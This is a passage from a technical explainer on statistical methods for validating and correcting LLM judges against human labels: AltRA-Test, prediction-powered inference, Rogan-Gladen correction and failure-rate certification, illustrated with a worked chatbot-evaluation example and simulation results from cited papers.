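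This makes the test very strict when annotators agree closely. In the chatbot team's example, the annotators never disagree, so R_h is 1 and the margin is zero. The team's judge, which differs from them on 9.5% of answers, fails whatever value of c the team picks. Even an exact copy of the annotators would fail, because its adjusted gap would be zero and the test requires a gap above zero. With the same labels, the judge passed the alt-test at a margin of 0.15.

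Chance correction also helps the test reject a program that gives every summary the same rating. The unweighted alt-test would pass a program that rated every summary 5 if annotators gave that rating to 89% of summaries. Suppose the human alpha for "5" against "anything lower" is 0.5. Putting the program on a panel of three makes the label 5 more common, which lowers the disagreement expected by chance, and alpha drops to about 0.22. The program fails because this drop is larger than the margin of 0.05.

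### What Omar and colleagues prove

As the number of items grows, the chance of passing a judge whose true loss is at least as large as the margin settles at 5% or less. The chance of passing a judge with a smaller loss approaches 1. The proof requires the following:

- The items are independent draws from the same source, and each has at least k human labels.
- The set of possible labels is fixed and finite, and the humans use more than one of them. (Otherwise the expected disagreement is zero and alpha has no value.)
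- The judge's effect on agreement varies from item to item, which rules out the case of the exact copy.
- The researcher fixes the judge, the prompt and c without looking at the test items.
- The number of bootstrap repetitions grows as well.

The test tends to be conservative because each repetition draws new panels as well as new items. This spreads out the adjusted gaps and can make the 5% quantile lower than necessary.

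The first condition also determines which annotators the result applies to. If each item gets its own random draw from a large pool of annotators, the variation from sampling items already includes the variation from sampling annotators, so the guarantee covers the whole pool. If the same three people label everything, it covers only those three, as with the alt-test. Many crowdsourced datasets fall between these cases. Each worker labels a few dozen items, so the items are not quite independent, because one worker's habits affect many of them.

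### Simulations with known labels

The proof concerns very large samples and losses of agreement. Omar and colleagues ran simulations to find out what happens with a few hundred items, and whether the test passes judges that are more accurate. They followed the simulations of Calderon and colleagues, in which annotators replace some of the true labels with random draws. Six annotators shared one noise rate and the judge had its own, and both rates ranged from 10% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points.

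Judges less noisy than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Noisier judges passed less than 5% of the time at every sample size. On tasks with only two labels, the less noisy judges passed less often, reaching 82% even with 200 items. A team that collects accept-or-reject labels should therefore plan for more than the 100 items that Omar and colleagues recommend as a minimum.

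The low pass rate for noisier judges owes something to sample size. In these simulations the humans' true alpha is the square of the share of labels they leave intact, so the margin translates directly into noise rates:

| Human noise rate | Human alpha | Margin | Noisiest judge within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.019 | 13% |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.051 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.075 | 72% |

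Two of the ten combinations with a noisier judge fall within the margin: a judge with 40% noise alongside humans with 30%, and a judge with 50% alongside humans with 40%. The second passed in only 8% of runs with 200 items. By the theorem, both would pass almost every time with enough items, and the overall pass rate for noisier judges would rise to about 20%. The margin is meant to let slightly worse judges pass, so a researcher with thousands of labeled items shouldn't expect the test to catch nearly every judge that is worse than the humans.

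Omar and colleagues ran the alt-test and a one-sided version of the STT on the same simulated data, varying the margin of each test over a wide range. At settings where the tests passed equally few of the noisier judges, AltRA-Test passed more of the less noisy ones. The advantage was largest with few items and almost disappeared with many. They suggest that AltRA-Test makes better use of the labels because it pools them into one statistic instead of splitting them by annotator. The tests ranked in the same order for three different distributions of labels and for annotators with individual biases. However, Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test themselves, and nobody else appears to have repeated the comparison yet.

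On real data, the two main tests disagree more often than one might expect from the simulations. On the nine datasets with enough labels per annotator for both tests, the verdicts matched in 68 of 94 cases when the alt-test's margin was 0.1. The totals were similar (44 passes for AltRA-Test and 42 for the alt-test), but on a dataset of ironic remarks AltRA-Test passed nine judges and the alt-test none, while on DICES-350 AltRA-Test passed four and the alt-test nine. On rated summaries, the small open model Qwen3-8B beat all three annotators in the alt-test, although it lowered the panel's alpha from 0.60 to about 0.51. These datasets have no true labels, so we cannot tell which test was right.

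### Eighteen judges on twenty datasets

The main study covered text, images, audio and video, with 300 items per dataset and panels of three. The 18 judges included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 as well as open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some models cannot process every kind of input, which left 201 pairs of judge and dataset.

With a standard prompt that asked the model to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 of the 201 pairs (35%). In 49 of these, the mixed panel agreed better than the human one. Another four judges matched or raised agreement but failed because 300 items left too much uncertainty.

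When Omar and colleagues counted a judge as passing if it passed with any of up to five prompting methods, the total rose to 95 (47%). This higher figure calls for some caution because they chose the prompt using the same items as the test, which breaks one of the theorem's conditions. If the results were independent, a judge with a 5% chance of wrongly passing with each of five prompts would have about a 23% chance of passing with at least one. The results aren't independent, so the true figure is lower, but a team that wants the 5% guarantee should choose its prompt using different items.

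The task mattered more than the judge or the prompt. Every text judge passed when inferring star ratings from restaurant reviews. On four tasks no judge passed, and the results with the standard prompt suggest different reasons:

| Task | Human alpha | Margin | Best mixed alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how lonely a writer is | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.61 |
| Rate the quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.013 | 0.85 |
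| Rate the severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.047 | 0.50 |
| Rate how persuasive an argument is | 0.31 | 0.069 | 0.18 |

On loneliness and persuasiveness, the judges clearly didn't rate as the people did. On image captions, agreement fell by only 0.02 with the best judge on the panel, but this was still too much because the people agreed so closely with each other. On hate speech, the best judges failed even though the average drop in agreement was within the margin, and a larger sample might have let them pass.

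Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed about 110. With three labels per item, that is around 330 human labels.

### When the humans barely agree

A margin that grows with disagreement can let a random judge pass when human agreement is low. On a panel of three, if one member is a judge that assigns labels at random, in the same proportions as the humans, only one of the three pairs agrees more than chance would predict, so alpha falls to a third of its former value. If the human alpha is 0.6, the loss is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04, so the judge fails. If the human alpha is 0.1, the loss is 0.067 and the margin is 0.09, so the judge counts as an acceptable replacement. The loss equals the margin at a human alpha of 0.13.

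In the simulations, a random judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues based their minimum human alpha of 0.2 on these results, but that minimum leaves less room for error than the simulations suggest. By the arithmetic above, a random judge would also pass when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.13 if there were enough items, and an alpha estimated from 100 items can easily be off by several hundredths.

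Human alpha is below 0.2 on five of the 20 datasets, most of which ask people which of two generated images, videos or voices they prefer. On one dataset of speech-quality ratings, where human alpha was 0.05, all seven audio judges passed with their best prompts. Omar and colleagues report such results for completeness and take them to mean only that replacing one of these annotators with the judge would change little, because the annotators already agree so little. The 95 still includes these passes.

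### Groups that see things differently

Omar and colleagues also simulated a pool of annotators made up of a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer random errors than the human annotators.

When a study has to represent both groups, and the researcher knows which group each label came from, the researcher can solve the problem by running the test within each group, drawing panels only from that group's labels. DICES-350 suits this well. It is the 350-conversation part of a collection that *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes, built to show how safety ratings vary with the rater's background. In this part, 123 people rated every conversation, and Omar and colleagues divided them into 13 overlapping groups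 by age, education, gender and race.

Four judges passed with the whole pool of raters: Gemma-3-12B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and Luna failed in that group and two others. Omar and colleagues conclude that testing by group reveals a mismatch that pooling averages out.

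The evidence for a mismatch is weak, though. Every failing quantile was only slightly below zero. With so many groups, some failures are likely even for a good judge. A judge with a 95% chance of passing in each of 13 independent groups would pass in all of them only about half the time. Human alpha was below 0.2 in eight of the groups, so the passes there are weak evidence too. The pooled result also depends on panel size, since three more judges passed when Omar and colleagues used panels of ten instead of three. A researcher who plans to test by group would need more items and a correction for multiple tests, and should decide beforehand which groups matter.

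Without group labels, a researcher can use the equivalence version of AltRA-Test, which also requires that the judge not raise alpha by more than the margin. This version correctly rejects most judges that are too consistent. With c at 0.1 and 200 items, the pass rate for judges less noisy than the humans fell from 98% to 3%. But it also rejects many judges that are exactly as noisy as the humans. With c raised to 0.125, those equally noisy judges passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200, and 52% with 300.

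## Correcting many judge labels with a few human labels

The chatbot team's judge fails AltRA-Test, but it can still help the team estimate what share of answers people would accept. Combining the judge's labels with the 200 human labels gives an estimate as precise as one from more than 400 human labels alone. The team uses the human labels to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's estimate. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method based on this idea. For a simple average, the method is the same as the difference estimator in survey statistics.

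### Averaging the judge, then subtracting its error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses two random samples from the same source. One has n items with both a human label Y and a judge label F. The other has N items, usually many more, with a judge label only. The estimate of the average human label is

estimate = (average of F over the N items) − (average of F − Y over the n items)

The second average is the rectifier. In a typical sample of 200 answers, the team's judge accepts 12 that the humans reject and rejects 7 that the humans accept, so the rectifier is (12 − 7) / 200 = 0.025. The judge accepts 72.5% of the other 10,000 answers, so the estimate is 0.725 − 0.025 = 0.70.

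The estimate is unbiased for the average human label, E[Y], and the proof takes two lines:

E[estimate] = E[F] − (E[F] − E[Y])

= E[Y]

The judge's average, E[F], cancels because both samples come from the same source. The proof doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so it holds even for a judge that labels answers at random. It does require the team to choose the judge and its prompt before looking at the 200 human labels. If the team adjusted the prompt to fit those labels, the judge would make fewer errors on them than on the other 10,000 answers, and the rectifier would correct only part of the judge's bias. The proof also concerns only Y, not the true acceptance rate of 0.60.

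Accuracy matters for the width of the interval. The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add up:

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √( Var(F − Y)/n + Var(F)/N )

In the example, Var(F − Y) is 0.094 and Var(F) is 0.199. The first term is therefore 0.00047 and the second 0.00002, which gives 0.70 ± 0.043. About 96% of the variance comes from the 200 answers in the rectifier. The human labels alone give a wider interval, 0.70 ± 0.064, because Var(Y) is 0.21, more than twice Var(F − Y).

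### Choosing how much weight the judge gets

Plain PPI can also make the interval wider. With a coin-tossing judge, F − Y varies more than Y does, and the team would get ±0.095, which is worse than ignoring the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ:

estimate = (average of Y over n) + λ × (average of F over N − average of F over n)

With λ = 0 this is the human average, and with λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The judge's labels help correct for chance differences between the 200 labeled answers and answers in general, since the labeled ones may be a little better or worse. If the judge accepts 75% of them but only 72.5% of the other 10,000, the labeled answers are probably better than the rest, and the formula lowers the human average.

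The variance is smallest when

λ = Cov(Y, F) / ( (1 + n/N) × Var(F) )

For yes-or-no labels, Cov(Y, F) / Var(F) is the human acceptance rate among answers the judge accepts minus the rate among answers it rejects. Here those rates are 92% and 13%, so the difference is 0.79. Dividing it by 1 + 200/10,000 gives λ = 0.77. In the lucky draw above, the team would lower the human average by 0.77 × 2.5, or about 1.9 points.

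The table shows the half-width of the team's interval for four judges, each with 200 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. With the human labels alone, the half-width is 0.064.

| Judge | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
|---|---|---|
| The team's judge | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accepts everything | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.095 | 0.064 |
| Always gives the opposite of the human label | 0.127 | 0.009 |

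The last judge is as informative as a perfect one, and tuning exploits this by making λ negative.

Tuning can also help a lot with an ordinary judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated human labels with a variance of 1 and made predictions by adding random noise to them. When the noise also had a variance of 1, the tuned intervals were much narrower than both the plain PPI and the human-only intervals. This is because Var(F − Y) equals Var(Y) in this case, so plain PPI gains nothing, while the best weight of about one half cuts the variance in half.

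In practice, the team has to estimate λ from its own labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the corrected estimate is exactly unbiased only when λ doesn't depend on those labels. When λ is estimated, the coverage and the guarantee that using the judge never makes the estimate worse both hold for large samples, but only approximately with a few dozen labels.

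### How many human labels the judge is worth

With the best λ, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(Y) / n) × (1 − r² / (1 + n/N))

where r is the correlation between judge and human labels. The first factor is the variance of the human labels alone, and the second is the judge's contribution. Dividing n by the second factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. As N grows, the effective sample size approaches n / (1 − r²).

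In the example, r² is 0.59, so combining the 200 human labels with judge labels can never give a more precise estimate than 491 human labels would alone. The table shows how quickly the team approaches that limit as it adds judge labels.

| Judge-only labels | Half-width of interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 200 |
| 200 | 0.053 | 284 |
| 2,000 | 0.043 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 0.041 | 477 |
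| Unlimited | 0.041 | 491 |

The first 2,000 judge labels narrow the interval as much as 233 more human labels would, and all further judge labels together are equivalent to another 58. After that, the team can narrow the interval only by labeling more answers by hand or finding a judge that correlates better with people. The judge reduces the number of human labels the team needs by nearly 60%, but no number of judge labels can replace all of them as long as r is below 1.

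*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased estimator that uses the same two samples has a lower variance than tuned PPI. The proof treats the judge as a black box, so it does not cover estimators that also use features of the items.

Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for yes-or-no labels in large samples, and show when tuned PPI can be improved for graded labels. Tuned PPI effectively assumes that the expected human label rises linearly with the judge's score. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and people reject nearly everything below 8 and accept nearly everything else. A flexible model that predicts the human label from the judge's score could then require fewer human labels than tuned PPI with any single weight.

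### When the judge is weak

Suppose a judge agrees with a person on which of two responses is better in 68% of comparisons, and that both choose each side half the time. The correlation is then 0.36 and r² is 0.13. Even with unlimited judge labels, 200 human labels give an estimate only as precise as 230 human labels would alone. Plain PPI would make the estimate worse, only as precise as one from 156 human labels. With many judge labels, plain PPI helps only if Cov(Y, F) / Var(F) is above one half, and for this judge it is 0.36.

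Tuned PPI can also give zero weight to a judge whose predictions are informative. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct a case in which the predictions fall as the human label rises on one half of the items and rise with it on the other half. The two patterns cancel, so the overall correlation and the best λ are both zero. They propose using the predictions only on the items where they help, and applying the same filter to both samples so that the estimate stays unbiased. In this example, filtering at the midpoint lowers the variance by up to 16%. However, the analyst has to find the useful region, and Xu and Sun's procedure learns it from the same scarce human labels.

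Xu and Sun also cite evidence that tuned PPI often brings small or negligible gains in practice. This is unsurprising given the formula, under which even a correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the human labels.

### Win rates, regression coefficients and rankings

A win rate is an average, so everything above applies to it. If Y is 1 when a person prefers system A's response and 0 when they prefer B's, E[Y] is the share of comparisons that A wins. When people score each system's output separately, the analyst can use the difference between the two scores on the same input. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for machine translation and shows that the share of human labels saved is about the squared correlation between the human and the automatic score *differences*. This can be much lower than the correlation between the scores themselves.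 A judge's scores may reflect how hard each sentence is to translate but say little about which translation is better. Difficulty lowers both systems' scores, so its effect cancels out in the difference. The paper proposes choosing between automatic metrics by averaging this squared correlation over all pairs of systems.

For a regression coefficient, the analyst corrects the fit instead of the average. Suppose the team wants to know how much an answer's length affects whether people accept it. If the judge likes long answers more than people do, a regression on judge labels exaggerates the effect. This can happen even if the judge's acceptance rate is exactly right, because what matters is whether its errors are related to length. PPI chooses the coefficients that minimize

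(loss on the n human labels) + λ × (loss on the N judge labels − loss on the n judge labels)

where the loss measures how badly the regression fits. The original version of PPI had to test possible values one by one for models such as logistic regression, which is impractical with more than two or three coefficients. PPI++ computes the estimate and its interval directly. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) uses a two-stage version, in which a language model's labels for individual messages feed into a language profile of each person, and the profiles feed into a regression on how peers affect one another. The analyst can tune the weight at either stage or at both.

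To rank systems, the analyst can estimate each system's score with PPI and sort the results. The correction matters even when agreement is high, because a judge's bias can differ from one system to the next (Dorner and colleagues). A judge with 90.5% agreement could score one system 9.5 points too high and another 9.5 points too low, so only a gap of more than 19 points guarantees the right order. When Dorner and colleagues replaced the answer key of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with the answers of Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, the ranking of the top ten models changed drastically. PPI removes this bias for each system. Choosing a separate λ for every pair can make the comparisons more precise, but then A may rank ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A.

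In 2023, Egami and colleagues proposed a closely related method, design-based supervised learning (DSL), for social scientists who use language models to label text. It gives every item a corrected label. Items without a human label keep the predicted one. For the rest, the analyst adds to the predicted label the difference Y − F divided by the probability that the item was chosen for human labeling. In the example this probability is 200 in 10,200, so the difference is multiplied by 51. An answer that the judge accepts and the human rejects gets the value 1 − 51 = −50. These values make no sense individually, but their average is almost exactly the plain PPI estimate, and the analyst can use them as the outcome in an ordinary regression. The full method also trains a model on the human-labeled items to improve the predictions. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard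 Labels* (2026) proposes a method that needs no trusted labels, but still recommends DSL and PPI when researchers can collect such labels and have reason to doubt the new method's assumptions about errors.

### Savings in practice

In 2018, before language models became judges, Chaganty and colleagues applied essentially the same correction to automatic text metrics and gained only about 10%. Dorner and colleagues report this result and also review later studies that used PPI with model judges. In those studies, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50% and never doubled.

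*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a gain slightly above that range. The paper estimates how many of the top four product search results are relevant, using 30 queries labeled by humans and 60,000 judged by a model.

| Labels used | Standard error | Effective sample size | Cost of judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 4.45 | 30 | none |
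| With Claude 3 Haiku | 3.86 | 40 | $79 |
| With Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.50 | 49 | $946 |

The effective sample sizes follow from the squared ratio of the standard errors. By this measure, Sonnet's 60,000 judgments improved the estimate about as much as 19 human-labeled queries would have. Most of the money spent on them was unnecessary, because 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query. The formula predicts this plateau, since the factor 1 + n/N is already down to 1.01 at 100 judge labels per human label. Both judges date from 2024, and a current model might correlate better with people.

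Divekar also ranked three versions of a working search system with 8,400 judge labels and 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking, and the winning version raised daily sales by about 4%. The judge labels alone could not separate the versions, because the judge overrated all of them. The example shows that the correction works outside a benchmark, but it doesn't show how much the judge added, because Divekar doesn't report how the 100 human labels alone would have ranked the versions.

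### Why the saving often stops at a factor of two

The saving depends on the system being evaluated as well as on the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that r² is at most one half whenever

0.5 ≤ (judge's agreement with the human labels) ≤ (evaluated system's score)

If the judge makes mistakes in judging at least as often as the system makes mistakes in its task, judge labels can at most double the effective sample size, however many there are. A system's output counts as a mistake here if it is not right or acceptable according to the trusted labels.

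A small example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose 95 of a chatbot's 100 answers are acceptable, and the judge disagrees with the humans on five. In the best case, the judge catches all five bad answers and wrongly rejects five good ones. Even then, only half of its rejections are correct, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about which answers are bad. Here r² is 0.47, and the effective sample size grows by a factor of 1.9. The factor would be lower if some of the five errors were missed bad answers.

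The chatbot team is not under this limit, because its judge agrees with the humans on 90.5% of answers and the chatbot's score is only 70%. That is how 200 labels could do the work of 477. Now suppose the company releases a better chatbot, of whose answers people accept 95%, and the judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. Its agreement rises to 94%, but r² falls from 0.59 to 0.33, and 200 human labels do the work of 300 at most. (The human-only interval also shrinks, to ±0.030, because scores near 100% vary less. The judge just has less to add.)

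High agreement is therefore a poor guide to how many human labels a judge will save. A judge that accepted 95% of this better chatbot's answers at random would agree with the humans 90.5% of the time, as often as the team's judge does on the old chatbot's answers. Its acceptance rate would also match the humans', but it would save no human labels.

Dorner and colleagues were considering the evaluation of new models, which may well be better than any available judge. Whether the condition holds depends on the task. When judging an answer takes the same skill as giving one, as in a multiple-choice test where the judge's own answers serve as the key, a weaker judge's agreement will usually be below the stronger model's score. The limit can then be much tighter. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others.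 Whenever the new model is wrong, the judge has made the same mistake and marks the answer as correct. The effective sample size then grows by at most 12.5%.

In their measurements, the savings factor mostly stayed below two, even where the condition did not hold. On MMLU, it exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted experts' choices between chatbot responses, it came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. Using the probability the judge assigned to the answer, instead of its yes-or-no verdict, raised the savings somewhat. The factor then also slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the smaller Llama 3 70B.

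The limit rises as the judge gets better relative to the system. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could at best multiply the effective number of human labels by four, and one that makes a quarter as many could at best multiply it by eight. Judges can have such an advantage when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when plenty of data exists to train a specialized judge, or when the system under test is a small, cheap model.

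Splitting the items into groups and applying PPI within each could also help, because a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. Dorner and colleagues tried this with the 57 subjects of MMLU. The factor exceeded two in six subjects when a Claude model judged GPT-4, and in one subject when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge.

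## Correcting the judge by its measured error rates

PPI corrects the judge with a single number, its average error. An older method uses two, the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It comes from medicine, where tests for a disease also miss some cases and raise false alarms. If a screening test wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, using it to survey a town where everyone is healthy would give an estimated disease rate of 10%. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that estimates the share of people with the disease from the share who test positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to model judges.

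### Solving for the human rate

Let θ be the share of answers that people would accept, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge accepts a share q1 of the answers people accept, and wrongly accepts a share 1 − q0 of the rest. Its overall acceptance rate is therefore

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

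In the chatbot team's sample of 200, people accept 140 answers and the judge accepts 133 of those, so q1 is 0.95. People reject the other 60 and the judge rejects 48 of those, so q0 is 0.80. The judge accepts 0.725 of the other 10,000 answers, so the estimate is (0.725 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.70. Because q1 and q0 are measured against human labels, this is an estimate of the human acceptance rate, not the true rate of 0.60.

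The first equation also implies that this judge's uncorrected rate is too high for any chatbot whose human acceptance rate is below 80% and too low for any chatbot above that. The gap between any two chatbots shrinks to three-quarters of its size. For example, chatbots with human rates of 70% and 95% would get 72.5% and 91.25% from the judge.

### When the judge is close to guessing

A judge that ignores the answers accepts good and bad ones equally often, so q0 + q1 equals 1 and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the estimate.

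Suppose the team's judge had a sensitivity and specificity of both 0.60 and accepted 54% of answers. With these exact rates, the formula gives 0.70. If the team measured the specificity as 0.55, the estimate would be 0.60, and if it measured 0.65, the estimate would be 0.76. An error of 5 points in specificity is normal when it is measured on 60 answers. With the team's actual judge, the same error moves the estimate by only about 2 points.

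The estimate can also fall below 0 or above 1. If the team's judge accepted 97% of a batch of answers, the formula would give 1.03. Because the estimate is a ratio of measured quantities, it is unbiased only in large samples, whereas plain PPI is unbiased in samples of any size. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen was considerably biased with 20 human labels. With so few labels, one of the two classes may contain only about three items, too few to measure an error rate.

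### An interval that counts both samples

The estimate depends on three measured quantities, and each adds to its variance:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/n1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here N is the number of judge-only labels, and n1 and n0 are the numbers of answers that people accepted and rejected. The team's three terms in the brackets are 0.00002, 0.00024 and 0.00017, which give an interval of 0.70 ± 0.054. If the team treated the measured error rates as exact, it would keep only the first term and report ±0.012, which is far too narrow.

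For small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind each error rate, so that a judge that made no mistakes in the sample doesn't count as perfect. They also shift the center of the interval slightly. In simulations with 200 human labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the intervals had close to 95% coverage at every acceptance rate. Intervals from the judge labels alone had almost no coverage, except at a few rates where the judge's errors nearly cancelled. They also tested the method on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals for six models had 95% to 99% coverage.

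An analyst can narrow the interval by choosing how many answers of each class to include in the human-labelled set. Lee and colleagues show that when both rates are near 1, the best ratio is roughly

n0 / n1 = (1/p − 1) × √( (1 − q0) / (1 − q1) )

They propose labeling about ten answers of each class first to get rough error rates, then using the formula to divide up the rest. The team would aim for 86 rejected and 114 accepted answers instead of 60 and 140, which would only narrow its interval from ±0.054 to ±0.052. This split is also hard to achieve, because nobody knows whether people will reject an answer until someone has labeled it. To find 86 rejected answers by random sampling, the team would have to label nearly 290 answers, and it would do better to use all of those labels. Choosing the split makes more sense when a company already has a stock of answers with known labels.

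### Why PPI is more precise

Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect. Tuned PPI does better still. The table shows the half-width of the team's 95% interval for four judges, with 200 human labels drawn at random and 10,000 judge labels. The human labels alone give ±0.064.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Plain PPI | Tuned PPI |
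|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.094 | 0.062 | 0.053 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.161 | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.343 | 0.085 | 0.062 |

Rogan-Gladen loses precision because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores the direct evidence that people accepted 140 of the 200 answers. By the variance formula, the team's Rogan-Gladen estimate is as precise as a plain average of 277 human labels. The team's own plain average uses 200 labels, and tuned PPI is as precise as an average of 477, the sum of the two. They add up because, as the formulas of Chen and colleagues imply, the best estimate for yes-or-no labels is equivalent to a weighted average of the human rate and the Rogan-Gladen estimate, with more weight on the more precise one.

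Rogan-Gladen can therefore be worse than having no judge. Even with unlimited judge labels, it beats the average of the human labels only if the squared correlation r² is above one half. Combined with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, this means that Rogan-Gladen never helps when the judge errs at least as often as the system it evaluates. If people accept half of the answers and the judge is equally accurate on accepted and rejected answers, the judge has to be right at least 85% of the time for the method to help. At 90% accuracy, the method helps only for acceptance rates between 17% and 83%.

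Lee and colleagues tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B, an early open model, and other models. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Lee and colleagues take the Arena result to mean that human-only evaluation is still better there, but this applies only to their estimator, because tuned PPI is never less precise in large samples than the human labels alone.

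With few human labels, Rogan-Gladen gives much wider intervals than tuned PPI. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human labels per pair. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuned PPI. By the standard formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so judges this weak did not make the estimates more precise.

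### Certifying a low failure rate

Sometimes a team needs a decision instead of an estimate, such as whether a system fails rarely enough to release. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the error-rate correction into a test for this. The null hypothesis is that the system's failure rate is at or above a limit L, and rejecting it certifies the system. The significance level is therefore meant to cap the probability of certifying a system whose failure rate is at or above L.

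Suppose the chatbot team wants to certify that people reject fewer than 35% of answers. The judge rejects 80% of the answers people reject and 5% of those they accept. If the human rejection rate were exactly 35%, the judge would reject

L′ = 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.3125

of all answers. The test compares the judge's actual rejection rate with a cutoff somewhat below L′:

cutoff = L′ − 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/N + L² × q0(1 − q0)/n0 + (1 − L)² × q1(1 − q1)/n1 )

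The last two terms allow for errors in the measured specificity and sensitivity, so the cutoff gets stricter when there are fewer human labels. In a typical sample it is 0.276. The judge rejects 27.5% of answers on average, so the team passes about half the time. The chances of certification under different tests are roughly as follows, given that people actually reject 30%:

| Test | Chance of certification |
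|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 43% |
| Measured error rates | 52% |
| Plain PPI | 73% |
| Tuned PPI | 77% |
| Error rates known exactly | over 99% |

Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and on three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers. Tests based on PPI usually had more power than theirs, especially with poor judges, and every practical test had much less power than one given the true error rates. They argue that their test is more informative because it shows how the judge errs and helps users choose a better one. But a team that uses PPI can calculate the same two error rates from its human labels, so it doesn't have to give up power to get them.

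Their abstract states that the procedure controls false certification in finite samples, but the theorem only caps the probability at 5% plus a remainder of unspecified size that shrinks as the samples grow. The remainder can be very large when failures are rare. Suppose the limit is 2%, the system fails exactly 2% of the time, and the 200 human labels include four failures. The judge flags 80% of failures and never flags a good answer. It has a 41% chance of flagging all four failures in the sample. In that case it looks perfect, so both terms for uncertainty about the judge are zero and the cutoff is 1.77%, while the judge flags only about 1.6% of the 10,000 answers. Overall, the system would be wrongly certified about 37% of the time.

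Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest exact intervals for the error rates as a remedy. Adding an imaginary success and failure, as Lee and colleagues do, would also prevent the mistake in this example. A safeguard like these is essential because many systems that need a safety certificate are supposed to fail rarely.

### Putting bounds on the error rates

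If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, its 10,000 judge labels alone would be as informative as about 5,900 human labels (last row of the power table). The limit is 491 when the team has to measure those rates on 200 answers. A user who already knows something about the judge might therefore gain a lot by using that knowledge.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* describes constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels most probable. The method uses six counts: the four combinations of human and judge label in the human-labelled sample, and the numbers of answers the judge accepted and rejected in the sample without human labels. The constraints limit sensitivity and specificity to plausible ranges. Without them, the estimated failure rate has the same large-sample precision as the estimate from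 tuned PPI.

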